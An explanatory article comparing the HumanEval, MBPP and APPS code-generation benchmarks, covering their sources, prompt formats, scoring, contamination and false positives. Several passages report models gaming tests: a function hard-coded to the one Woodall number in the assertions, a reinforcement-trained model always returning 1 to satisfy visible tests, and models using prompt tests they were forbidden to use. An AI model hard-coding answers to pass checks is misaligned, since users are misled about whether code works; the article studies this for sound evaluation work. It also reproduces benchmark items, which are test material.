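JavaScript, which GitHub had recommended from the start, came last, behind a language that GitHub didn't mention. Java came first and Python second, but with 33 problems, Java's lead over Python could easily be luck. Copilot solved seven problems in Java but not in Python, and two in Python but not in Java. If it were equally good at both, a split at least that uneven would still occur nearly one time in five. Java's lead over JavaScript is harder to explain by luck, because Copilot solved twelve problems in Java but not in JavaScript, and only two in JavaScript but not in Java.

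Some of the difference comes from how Copilot works as a product. For a problem about paths through a grid of numbers, its answers in Java, JavaScript and Python all called a helper function, but only the Java answer included it, so the other two crashed. Copilot's developers told Nguyen and Nadi that it wasn't supposed to write helper functions at all, which means the Java answer worked because of unintended behaviour.

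Copilot's score within Python also depended on the problems. *Developer Experiences with a Contextualized AI Coding Assistant* (2023) reports that Yetistiren and colleagues ran Copilot on HumanEval in 2022 and got 28.7%, well below the 42% on LeetCode. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, because LeetCode rated 12 of its 33 problems "hard". A likely reason is that solutions to LeetCode problems are widely available online and may have been in Copilot's training data, whereas OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems from scratch.

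*GitHub Copilot* (2024) found that a later version of Copilot solved more than 72% of LeetCode's free problems across Java, C++, Python and Rust, and did better in Java and C++ than in Python.

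## How does MBPP differ from HumanEval?

OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval, while Google had crowdworkers write MBPP. For each MBPP problem, a worker wrote a short description of the task, a function that solves it, and three assertions that test the function.

Austin and colleagues reproduce the instructions given to the workers. Each description had to be clear enough for a person to write the program without asking questions. The function had to run on its own and return its result instead of printing it, so that an assertion could check the result. Tests of edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty list) were welcome but optional. Workers could consult the internet and help each other, as long as their answers were different enough.

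MBPP has 974 tasks, most involving arithmetic or lists. The reference solutions average 6.8 lines, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 50. Because the workers who wrote them could look things up, some solutions might also have been in the training data of Google's models. Austin and colleagues searched that data for matching lines of code and found that, for only 32 of the 974 tasks, a single document contained more than half of the solution's lines.

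HumanEval contains only test problems, so OpenAI had to collect other problems to train Codex-S. Google divided MBPP into 10 tasks to serve as examples in prompts, 500 for testing, 374 for fine-tuning and 90 for validation (checking a model during development). Researchers still use this division. *LightMTP* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes models on the 374 tasks and evaluates them on the 90. MBPP's larger test set also makes scores more precise. At a score of 60%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems alone is about 4 points either way with 500 problems, compared with 7.5 for HumanEval's 164.

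### Three assertions in the prompt

One MBPP task is to "find the smallest missing element in a sorted array". Below the description, the prompt lists three assertions and tells the model to satisfy them. The second one is:

```python
assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 6) == 3
```

The first assertion uses a list without gaps, the numbers from 0 to 6, so the right answer is 7.

There is no signature, so the model has to work out the function's name and parameters from the assertions. The description doesn't mention the two numbers after the list, which are the positions of its first and last elements. It also leaves open where the counting starts. The third assertion settles that, because the list begins with 1 and the right answer is 0. Google's largest model, with 137 billion parameters, wrote a function that passes all three:

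```python
def smallest_missing(arr, n, m):
    smallest = min(n, m)
    for i in range(n, m + 1):
        if arr[i] <= smallest:
            smallest += 1
    return smallest
```

People can need the assertions too. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a study in which programmers judged AI-written code for three MBPP tasks, including a near-copy of this one. Everyone who saw the input `[1, 2, 4, 6]` together with the result 0 correctly accepted it. Of those who had to supply the result themselves, half answered 3, although the task description stated that the numbers start from 0. The whole study had only 15 participants, so these groups were tiny.

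In HumanEval's format, the same task might look like this:

```python
def smallest_missing(arr, first, last):
    """Return the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not
    in the sorted list arr between the positions first and last.
    >>> smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15], 0, 6)
    3
    """
```

HumanEval grades a model's code with hidden tests, whereas MBPP uses the same three assertions that appear in the prompt, so a program can pass MBPP by handling only those three inputs.

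One MBPP task is to write a function that returns `True` for Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2ⁿ − 1 (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on), and `False` for all other numbers. The assertions use the inputs 383, 254 and 200, of which only 383 is a Woodall number. Google's largest model wrote a function that returns `True` only for 383. It passes, although it is wrong about every other Woodall number. One hidden test with a different Woodall number would have caught the error.

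Austin and colleagues found that the model rarely passed by copying answers out of the assertions in the prompt. With all three assertions in the prompt, it solved only 3 more problems than with one. That is a difference of 0.6 percentage points, about as much as the score moved when they repeated a run. If the model had mostly been copying answers, hiding two assertions should have lowered its score far more. The team also wrote harder tests for a sample of tasks, and most of the model's passing programs passed those too. But the comparison did not include prompts with no assertions, and even one assertion gives the function's name, the number of arguments and the form of the result.

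Later experiments found much larger effects from visible tests. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 difficult tasks from BigCodeBench, a Python test that relies heavily on library functions. The models' pass@1 ranged from 15.5% to 24.4% without tests in the prompt, and from 37.2% to 54.7% with all the tests in the prompt, including runs in which the prompt forbade the models to use them. Part of the gain is probably legitimate, because tests also show what a function should do.

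*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows hard-coding again, in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for passing a check. One HumanEval problem asks for the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. When the prompt included tests for 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, a model wrote a function that always returns 1. HumanEval normally hides its tests, which prevents this.

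### Why 59.6% is not twice Codex's score

The 59.6% in the MBPP paper's abstract and Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval measure different things. The MBPP figure is the share of the 500 test tasks that Google's largest model solved at least once in 80 attempts, and for many of those tasks only one or two attempts passed. Codex's 28.8% is the pass rate of single attempts. The comparable number for Google's model on MBPP is about 17%.

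| Measure | Google's 137-billion-parameter model on MBPP | 12-billion-parameter Codex on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that pass | 16.8% | 28.8% |
| Problems solved at least once | 59.6% (80 attempts) | 72.3% (100 attempts) |

Even these rows compare different models on different problems. Google's model also lacked Codex's extra training on code. It was trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, and web pages containing code made up less than 1% of that text.

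Counting a problem as solved if any of 80 answers passes makes more practical sense for MBPP than for HumanEval, because whoever writes an MBPP prompt already has the assertions needed to pick out a passing answer. However, a hard-coded answer like the Woodall one would also pass those assertions.

Solve rates on MBPP rose steadily with model size, from 244 million parameters to 137 billion. Fine-tuning on the 374 training tasks added about 10 percentage points at most sizes. Those programs are too few and too short to teach a model much Python, so the gain probably came largely from familiarity with this kind of task and its format. Codex-S's improvement on HumanEval may have the same explanation.

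The prompts also contained solved example tasks before the one to solve. The largest model solved 43.2% of the tasks with no examples, 55.2% with one and 58.4% with three. The choice of examples mattered a lot. One set led to a score of 60%, while many others did far worse. Some sets led to long, repetitive answers, and failed answers often reused a data structure from one of the examples.

With a weaker set of examples, the model still solved 19 tasks that it missed with the best set. Counting every task solved with at least one set raised the total from 59.6% to 66.4%. The headline score therefore depends on a well-chosen set of examples as well as on the model. HumanEval's standard prompts avoid this choice because they include no solved problems, although Codex's score changed when Chen and colleagues added some.

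Austin and colleagues also introduced MathQA-Python, a set of 23,914 mathematical word problems with short Python solutions, on which their largest model solved 81.2% after fine-tuning.

### Descriptions that leave things out

Despite the instructions, many MBPP descriptions are not clear enough to program from. Austin and colleagues give the example of a function to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", which could mean several things. Other tasks have odd parameters, such as a list followed by its length, which a Python function can get from the list.

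*MHPP* (2024) reports the same kinds of fault in the MBPP tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, got wrong. One task is to find sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. A programmer would naturally return `True` or `False`, or perhaps the sequences themselves, but the assertions require the text `'Found a match!'` or `'Not matched!'`, which the description doesn't mention.

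Another task asks for the product of the non-repeated elements of a list. This could mean multiplying each different value once, or leaving out every value that occurs more than once. For `[2, 2, 3]`, the first reading gives 6 and the second gives 3. Both readings pass the assertions, because the only value that repeats in them is 1, which doesn't change the product.

Google's team edited and checked part of the set by hand to remove such faults. According to the paper, this subset has 426 tasks, but the published file has 427, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)* shows. The editors gave functions ordinary signatures, stated what they should return, and dropped special conditions such as requiring a particular Python feature. They also repaired tests, such as those that required decimal numbers to match exactly, which can fail a correct program because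 of rounding.

Austin and colleagues then ran their models on the original and edited versions of 100 tasks, though the editing had changed only 71 of them. The largest model solved 63% of the original tasks and 79% of the edited ones, again counting a task as solved if any of 80 answers was correct. A model with 8 billion parameters gained 10 points, and one with 68 billion gained 13.

Luck accounts for a little of the improvement. The largest model solved 16 tasks only in the edited version, though about two of these were identical in both versions. For most of the others, the original wording or tests had been the obstacle. Editing only the description changed the outcome for 15 tasks, and 11 of those descriptions had gained detail, such as an instruction to flatten a nested list before adding it up.

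Assertions didn't always make up for a vague description. One task is to count the most common words in a dictionary, and its assertions show that the function should return only the top four, in descending order. The model missed this despite having the assertions, but solved the task after a person told it to sort the words, reverse the order and return the first four. In an experiment on 50 of the edited tasks, up to four one-sentence hints of this kind raised the share of solved tasks from 30% to over 65%.

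### Which test is harder?

A fair comparison needs the same model, kind of prompt and measure on both tests. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) came close to this while translating both tests into 18 other programming languages. It added function signatures to the MBPP prompts and hid the assertions, which made their format similar to HumanEval's.

Under these conditions `code-davinci-002`, a later and stronger version of Codex, had a pass@1 of 60.3% on MBPP and 45.9% on HumanEval in Python. Across three models and 19 languages, MBPP was easier in 51 of 57 combinations, even though most HumanEval prompts include examples and these MBPP prompts had none. The 57 results aren't independent, since every language reuses the same problems, but MBPP was clearly the easier test for the models of 2022.

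Newer models show the opposite. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on HumanEval and on the 257 edited MBPP tasks in the test split. The models again received only a signature and a description. If an answer failed, the model got the error message and could try again, up to four times.

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | MBPP, first attempt | HumanEval, after retries | MBPP, after retries |
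|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 55.6% | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 67.7% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 65.4% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 72.0% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 70.8% | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 63.8% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 66.5% | 90.2% | 92.2% |

On the first attempt, all seven models did worse on MBPP than on HumanEval, by 7 to 23 points. After the retries, the gap was at most about 6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on MBPP.

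Arimbur suggests that the models recovered more on MBPP because they had more room to improve and because errors in short programs are easier to diagnose. Another likely cause is missing information in the task descriptions. When an assertion fails, Python's error message usually quotes the failing line, which would reveal the expected result and its format. A model that had returned `True` where the test required a particular phrase could then correct itself. The missing information would also explain why the order changed between 2022 and 2026. The older models often failed at the programming, which is simpler in MBPP. The newer ones can nearly always write such short functions, so more of their failures come from descriptions that don't specify the result, a problem that HumanEval's examples reduce.

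*Feedback Over Form* (2026) combined small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, into pipelines that ran one model's code and let another model repair it. Each of the 427 edited MBPP tasks was solved by at least one pipeline in at least one run, but there were seven HumanEval problems that no pipeline ever solved. Counting a task as solved after a single success is generous, but the result suggests that small models can solve any edited MBPP task if they get feedback and enough attempts.

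The prompt also varies between current versions of the test. The *MBPP* test in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made AI tests from the UK government, uses the same 257 tasks as Arimbur but keeps the assertions in the prompt. A model's first-attempt score could therefore be well above its score in Arimbur's table without the model being any better at Python.

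## How does APPS differ from HumanEval and MBPP?

OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems in HumanEval, and Google's crowdworkers wrote those in MBPP, for a machine to solve. APPS consists of existing problems written for people who were practising programming, preparing for job interviews or competing, so they are generally longer and harder than those in the other two tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues scraped the public pages of seven websites: AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, Codewars, HackerRank, Kattis and LeetCode. They wrote a program for each site to extract the text, and converted images of equations into typed formulas. They dropped problems that needed a picture, lacked solutions and tests, or closely resembled another problem in the set. Students on the team spent six months cleaning the rest.

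APPS has 10,000 problems, 131,777 test cases and 232,421 human-written solutions. Its problem descriptions average 293 words, more than four times the length of a HumanEval prompt. Its solutions average 18 lines, compared with 6.8 in MBPP.

APPS uses half of its problems for training and half for testing. The team chose the split to put most of the test cases in the testing half, which averages 21.2 per problem, compared with about five in the training half. Some testing problems still have only two test cases, which a wrong program can pass by luck.

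Each website rates difficulty on its own scale, so the team sorted the problems into three common levels. On Kattis, for example, a rating below 3 became "introductory", 3 to 5 became "interview" and anything higher became "competition".

| Level | Who should be able to solve it | Training problems | Testing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Most programmers with one or two years' experience | 2,639 | 1,000 |
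| Interview | Candidates in a technical job interview | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition | Entrants in the most advanced school and university contests | 361 | 1,000 |

One introductory APPS task is to count the vowels in a string. HumanEval has the same task with an extra rule about "y", so the easiest part of APPS overlaps with HumanEval in difficulty. Interview problems, which often need data structures such as trees or graphs, make up 60% of the half of APPS used for testing, so an overall score mostly reflects how a model does on them.

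### Functions and whole programs

APPS problems come in two formats. In the call-based format, the model gets starter code, usually the first line of a function, and the tests check what the function returns. This is close to HumanEval, except that the model has to copy the starter code into its answer. One problem describes a laser in a square room with mirrored walls and sensors in three of the corners. The function receives the length of a wall and the point where the beam first hits the east wall, and must return the number of the first sensor the beam reaches. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters answered with a function that looks up the result in a short list. For the example in the problem statement, it returns 0 instead of 2.

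In the standard input format, the model must write a whole program that reads its input as text and prints the answer. Chen and colleagues note that most of the testing problems use this format. Each test consists of an input text and the expected output text. Neither contains any Python, so the test could check a program in any language, although APPS runs only Python.

Here is one of these problems in shortened form. The input has two lines, a length n and a string of n digits from 1 to 9. A substring is any unbroken run of digits in the string, and it is even if the number it spells is even. The program must print how many even substrings there are, counting equal ones in different places separately. For the string `1234` the answer is 6, because 2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234 are all even. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 solved it with a program equivalent to this one, which has more descriptive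 variable names:

```python
length = int(input())
digits = input()
count = 0
for start in range(length):
    for end in range(start + 1, length + 1):
        if int(digits[start:end]) % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
print(count)
```

The first two lines read the input. A HumanEval problem would pass the string straight to a function, but here the model has to work out the input's layout from the problem statement. Python doesn't need the length of the string, but the program still has to read that line, or it would treat the length as the string of digits.

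The two loops then check whether each substring is even, which is correct but slow. A string of 4 digits has 10 substrings, and a string of 65,000 digits has about 2.1 billion. Even at ten million checks per second, a generous rate for Python, the program would need three and a half minutes, and contest websites usually stop a program after a few seconds.

A faster solution depends on a fact that the statement leaves out. A number is even exactly when its last digit is even, so the digits before it don't matter. An even digit in position 4 is the end of four even substrings, one for each possible starting point. The answer is therefore the sum of the positions of the even digits, which for `1234` is 2 + 4 = 6. The two loops shrink to one:

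```python
for i in range(length):
    if int(digits[i]) % 2 == 0:
        count += i + 1
```

This version needs 65,000 checks for the long string. Contest statements usually give the largest possible input, and experienced contestants use it to judge how fast their program has to be. So a model has to work out the input layout, the exact counting rule and the required speed from the statement, then come up with the shortcut itself.

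GPT-2's slow program passed all 18 of the problem's tests in APPS, so none of those tests can have included a string of close to 65,000 digits.

### Two ways to score an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues report two measures. P is the number of problems, C is the number of tests for a given problem, and r is 1 if the program passes a test and 0 if it fails.

```text
test case average = (1/P) × sum over problems of [ (1/C) × sum of r over the tests ]
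strict accuracy   = (1/P) × sum over problems of [ product of r over the tests ]
```

The test case average is the share of tests passed, averaged over problems, so it gives partial credit. Strict accuracy counts a problem only if the program passes every test. With one answer per problem, strict accuracy is the same measure as HumanEval's pass@1.

The two can rank models differently. Suppose two models each answer the same three problems:

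| Problem | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19 of 20 tests | 20 of 20 tests |
| Second | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Third | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Test case average | 81.7% | 66.7% |
| Strict accuracy | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Model A has the better average, but Model B solves twice as many problems. The third problem causes most of this mismatch because it has only two tests, so passing one of them counts as much as passing ten of the first problem's twenty.

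This happens with real models too. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, on 300 APPS problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 33.7% of the problems and Qwen solved 28.7%, but Qwen passed more tests on average, 47.1% compared with 43.6%.

Partial credit can also go to a program that does nothing useful. If a problem's answer is always "YES" or "NO", a program that prints "YES" every time may pass half of the tests. This may be why the smallest GPT-2 had a higher test case average on interview problems (6.93%) than on introductory ones (5.64%), although the share of interview problems it solved was only a third as large.

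Hendrycks and colleagues included the test case average because the models of 2021 solved so few problems that strict accuracy could hide progress. They expected later researchers to drop it. Two months later, Chen and colleagues dropped it and counted only fully correct answers.

Both formulas compare the program's output with one stored answer, so they can mark a correct program wrong when a problem has several right answers. One APPS problem asks for a way to colour the lines of a network so that no two lines of the same colour meet, using as few colours as possible. Swapping two colours everywhere gives another correct answer. Contest websites use a special checking program for such problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a model on a collection drawn partly from APPS, leaves out problems that need a special checker.

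### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on the training half of APPS. They also tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They didn't fine-tune it, but each prompt included two solved examples. These are the strict accuracies with one answer per problem:

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
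| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 1.00% | 0.33% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0% |

GPT-Neo's 3.9% is 39 problems out of 1,000, and with five attempts at each problem it reached 5.5%.

GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 APPS test problems, two at the introductory level and one at the interview level. In the interview problem, Mahmoud and Ehab take turns subtracting from a whole number n. Mahmoud goes first and must subtract an even number, Ehab must subtract an odd one, and whoever can't move loses. Mahmoud wins if n is even, because he can subtract all of it. If n is odd, any move he makes leaves an odd number, which Ehab takes, so the program only has to check whether n is even. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GPT-3 may have remembered the solution or made a lucky guess.

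About 59% of GPT-3's answers to introductory problems contained a syntax error, which stops Python from running the program, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. Some of GPT-3's broken programs would have been reasonable if indented correctly. GPT-3's results therefore show how little a large general model of the time could do without training on this kind of task. The model's size is not a fair guide to what it would have scored with such training.

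GPT-Neo's lead over GPT-2 is harder to interpret. Before training GPT-2 on Python files from GitHub, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every repository whose name or contents matched words such as "leetcode", "interview" or "solution". GPT-Neo was trained on GitHub code without this filter, so its training data may have included some of the answers. The researchers doubt that memorization explains all of the results, because the models did worse on harder problems, and a model that had memorized answers should do equally well at every level. But solutions to easy problems are shorter and probably more common online, so memorization could produce the same pattern.

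### Codex on APPS

Chen and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Codex on APPS without fine-tuning it on the training half. They added one example from the problem statement to the prompt to show the format, and gave each program three seconds per test.

| Codex, 12 billion parameters | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Best of 100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
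| Best of 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Best of 1,000, also counting programs that only ran out of time | 27.77% | 7.94% | 5.85% |
| One answer, chosen from 1,000 with the statement's examples | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |

The time limit mattered most on the harder problems. If programs that ran out of time without giving a wrong answer also count as correct, the interview score more than doubles. The higher score is an upper bound, because some of those programs might have printed a wrong answer if they had kept running.

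The last row shows a way of choosing an answer without knowing the hidden tests. Contest statements usually include sample inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues ran each of the 1,000 answers on three of these samples, discarded the ones that failed, and measured how often one of the remaining answers was right. On introductory problems the rate was 22.78%, compared with 20.20% for the best of 100 unfiltered answers. A programmer with the same samples could do this, but would have to generate 1,000 programs.

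The same model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one answer per problem, and 72.3% if any of 100 answers could count. On the introductory APPS problems, it solved 4.1% and 20.2% under the same two conditions.

The APPS format was unfamiliar to Codex, which had learned mainly from ordinary Python files, whereas most APPS answers are complete programs that read and print text. The problems are also harder, as the steep drop in scores from the introductory to the interview level suggests. Their longer descriptions contain more conditions to satisfy, and Codex was weak at following many instructions at once. APPS also has more tests per problem, which makes a faulty program more likely to fail.

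Fine-tuning probably mattered as well. On HumanEval, Codex solved more than four times as many problems as GPT-Neo with one attempt, 28.8% to 6.4%. On introductory APPS problems they were almost level, 4.1% to 3.9%, but GPT-Neo had been fine-tuned on 5,000 APPS problems and Codex on none. The comparison isn't exact, because Codex's answers were sampled at a temperature chosen for many attempts, which slightly lowers its single-attempt score.

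Austin and colleagues suspected that contest wording hides the algorithm, which may also explain part of the gap. The game between Mahmoud and Ehab fits this explanation well, since its story comes down to whether a number is even. The even substrings problem fits less well, because it has no story and its difficulty lies in spotting the shortcut.

Later work also gives the conjecture only limited support for APPS. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares APPS with xCodeEval, a collection of Codeforces problems, and describes the APPS problems as generally shorter, with less story and a more direct focus on inputs and outputs. A more direct test would be to reword the problems and see whether scores rise, and Specine, a system that Tang and colleagues tested, does something similar. It works out from a faulty program how the model understood the task, rewrites the prompt more clearly, and tries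 again. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 19.7% to 37.7% on APPS. But Specine can call the model up to 20 times per problem, and CURE, a rival system with the same number of calls, reached 37.3%. CURE trains the model further and doesn't reword anything, so Specine's improvement may come more from the extra attempts than from the clearer wording.

### APPS scores in 2025 and 2026

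Researchers still use APPS, mostly to test methods that help a model correct its own work. Tang and colleagues chose it over HumanEval and MBPP because modern models score almost perfectly on those two.

FixAudit trains one model both to repair a program and to write new tests that expose its remaining faults. *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has two small models answer separately, then revise their answers if they disagree. A larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, guides them during training; on its own, it scored 36.3% on APPS. *SEMAG* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses several copies of a model to plan, write, debug and debate a solution, with more steps for harder problems.

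| Study | Model | Model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 47.5% | 67.6% |

All of these models are either small or from 2024, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They do show that APPS leaves more room for improvement than the other two tests. With no added method, GPT-4o scored 91.5% on HumanEval, 62.8% on MBPP and 47.5% on APPS.

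The rows can't be compared, partly because the studies use different samples of the problems. Peng and colleagues tested 139, and their percentages fit a sample split almost evenly between the three difficulty levels. The full testing half has three times as many interview problems as problems at either other level. With that mix, the same results would give their method about 73% instead of 67.6%. Tang and colleagues sampled 300 problems according to the distribution of difficulty. Using a small sample also loses one of the main advantages of APPS, its size. For a score near 35%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems is about 5 points with 300 problems, but only 1.3 with all 5,000.

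Published collections of scores have the same weakness. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, gathered APPS results from many papers and warn that they didn't adjust for differences in prompts or test procedures. In their table, GPT-3.5 scores from 18.7% to 35.7%, depending on the method. GPT-4 with the CodeChain method scores 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems. Its overall score is listed as 61.5%, but the three figures average only about 52% when weighted by the number of test problems at each level.

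Researchers also use APPS to train models. *TACO*, a larger collection from 2023 with 25,433 training problems, includes problems from APPS, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses problems derived partly from APPS and TACO for reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues trained on TACO and tested on APPS, so they first searched for overlapping text and removed 482 of their 7,463 training problems.

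The table below compares the three tests in their original form.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 164 problems, all for testing | 974, of which 500 for testing | 10,000, of which 5,000 for testing |
| Source | OpenAI's researchers | Google's crowdworkers | Coding-challenge websites |
| Prompt | Signature and docstring, usually with examples | Description and three assertions | Full problem statement, sometimes with starter code |
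| Length of description | About 68 words for the whole prompt | Usually one sentence | 293 words on average |
| Tests per problem | 7.7 on average | 3 | 21.2 on average in the testing half |
| Can the model see the tests? | No, though some repeat the prompt's examples | Yes, all three | No, apart from examples in the statement |
| Kind of answer | The body of a function | A whole function | A whole program or a function |
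| Original metric | pass@k | Share of problems solved at least once in 80 attempts, and share of attempts that pass | Test case average and strict accuracy |

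## What does a high score leave unproved, even in Python?

A model that scores 95% on HumanEval has written about 156 short functions, each of which gave the right results on roughly eight inputs. Concluding that it programs well in Python requires assuming that the problems resemble the rest of Python programming, that the programs that pass are correct, and that the model worked out the answers instead of remembering them. Researchers have tested each assumption, and none holds completely. So many models now score above 90% that the test also barely distinguishes between them.

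### A small part of Python

For *PythonSaga*, five postgraduate computer science students, each with at least three years of experience in Python and competitive programming, labelled all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 164 from MBPP. For each problem, they picked the concept that mattered most for solving it from a list of 38, ranging from variables and arithmetic to parallel computing, and then rated the problem's difficulty.

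| Share of problems | HumanEval | MBPP sample |
|---|---|---|
| In the five most common concepts | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| In any basic concept | about 78% | about 78% |
| In an intermediate concept | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| In an advanced concept | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Rated easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Rated medium | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rated hard | 0.6% | 0% |

The five common concepts are mathematics, conditions and loops, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts never appeared, including trees, graphs, linked lists and object-oriented programming, which bundles data with the functions that work on it. (The paper gives 14 as 37.8% of the list, which fits a list of 37 concepts, not 38.) A model could score 100% on either test without being able to write a class. Only one HumanEval problem was rated hard.

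These labels are rough. Each problem gets one label, so a task that needs both arithmetic and recursion counts only once, and "easy" means easy for people who enter programming contests. The students all agreed on the difficulty of only 39% of the HumanEval problems. Such disagreement could move the percentages by several points, but it can't easily explain why 14 concepts are missing.

It is harder to say how much the gap matters. *PythonSaga* introduces its own test of 185 problems spread evenly over the concepts, and GPT-4 solved 12.4% of them with a single attempt at each. Some of that difficulty seems to come from the test itself. In the paper's sample problem, the docstring calls for user input, although the function already receives the number as an argument. One of the four printed tests expects the text "No, it is possible", which the reference solution never returns, though this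 may be a misprint. No model solved any problem on basic data structures in 20 attempts, although GPT-4 solved about a third of those on advanced data structures. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot handle the missing concepts.

*MHPP* gives better evidence for the same point. It sorted the HumanEval problems by what makes them hard, such as a description full of irrelevant detail, a newly invented rule, or a solution that depends on a mathematical shortcut. Basic problems made up 17.7% of the set, and problems that need only some familiarity with Python another 20.1%. Models made far fewer mistakes on these two groups than on the others. In MBPP, 77% of the problems were about mathematics or lists.

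The team then wrote 210 new problems, 30 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, with descriptions averaging 168 words. GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval but 51.1% on the new problems, and 36.3% on those with a shortcut.

One of the new problems has two towns on a straight road between two companies. Every morning, `a` people walk from the left town to the left company and `b` to the right one. From the right town, `c` people walk to the left company and `d` to the right one. Everyone walks at the same pace, and the function must count the encounters. Only the `b` and `c` groups walk towards each other, so the answer is `b * c`. GPT-4 returned `a * d + b * c`, which also counts people walking away from each other. For the docstring's example of 17, 31, 13 and 40 people, the right answer is 403, but GPT-4's formula gives 1,083. The code is trivial, and HumanEval has few problems that models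 fail in this way.

Scores on *MHPP* and HumanEval are closely correlated, so HumanEval's narrow coverage affects what a score means more than how models rank. But it does hide some gaps between models. DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model, came close to GPT-4o on HumanEval but trailed it by nine points on *MHPP*.

APPS covers more algorithms than the other two tests, but each answer is still a single program that solves a self-contained puzzle, whereas most paid programming consists of changing existing code.

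### Wrong programs that pass

A false positive is a wrong program that passes because the tests never trigger its bug. Before publishing MBPP, Google's researchers checked for false positives by taking 50 of the 500 test tasks and writing new tests designed to break programs that had passed the original three assertions.

One task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string. The original assertions use strings such as "hello" and "PHP", where the letter occurs only twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence also passes. All the programs from Google's largest model did this. A new test uses `hellolloll`, from which a correct program removes two of the six l's and returns `helollol`.

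The model solved 33 of the 50 tasks under the original assertions, but only 29 when its programs also had to pass the new tests. Four of the 33 solved tasks, or 12%, were therefore false positives. With so few tasks, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The method is also lenient, since a task counts as solved if even one of the model's 80 answers is correct.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended this kind of check to all of HumanEval. They built EvalPlus, which generates tests automatically. It shows ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and some of the existing tests, and asks for inputs that might expose a fault, which yields about 30 inputs per problem. It then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number, dropping an item from a list or repeating part of a string, until it has about 1,000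 more. The reference solution supplies the correct output for each.

Random changes can produce invalid inputs, such as a negative length. For 83 of the problems, Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions that every input must meet. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average, about 80 times as many as HumanEval.

One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer was equivalent to this:

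```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line is correct, but the third turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python's sets don't keep their elements in sorted order. Small numbers often happen to come out in ascending order, as they do in all of HumanEval's tests for this problem. If both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

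Liu and colleagues had each model write one answer per problem without randomness, so their percentages convert into whole numbers of problems. These are four of the 26 models:

| Model | Passed HumanEval | Also passed HumanEval+ | Share of passes that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that passed HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 20 | 17 | 15% | 2% |
| StarCoder, 15 billion | 56 | 48 | 14% | 7% |
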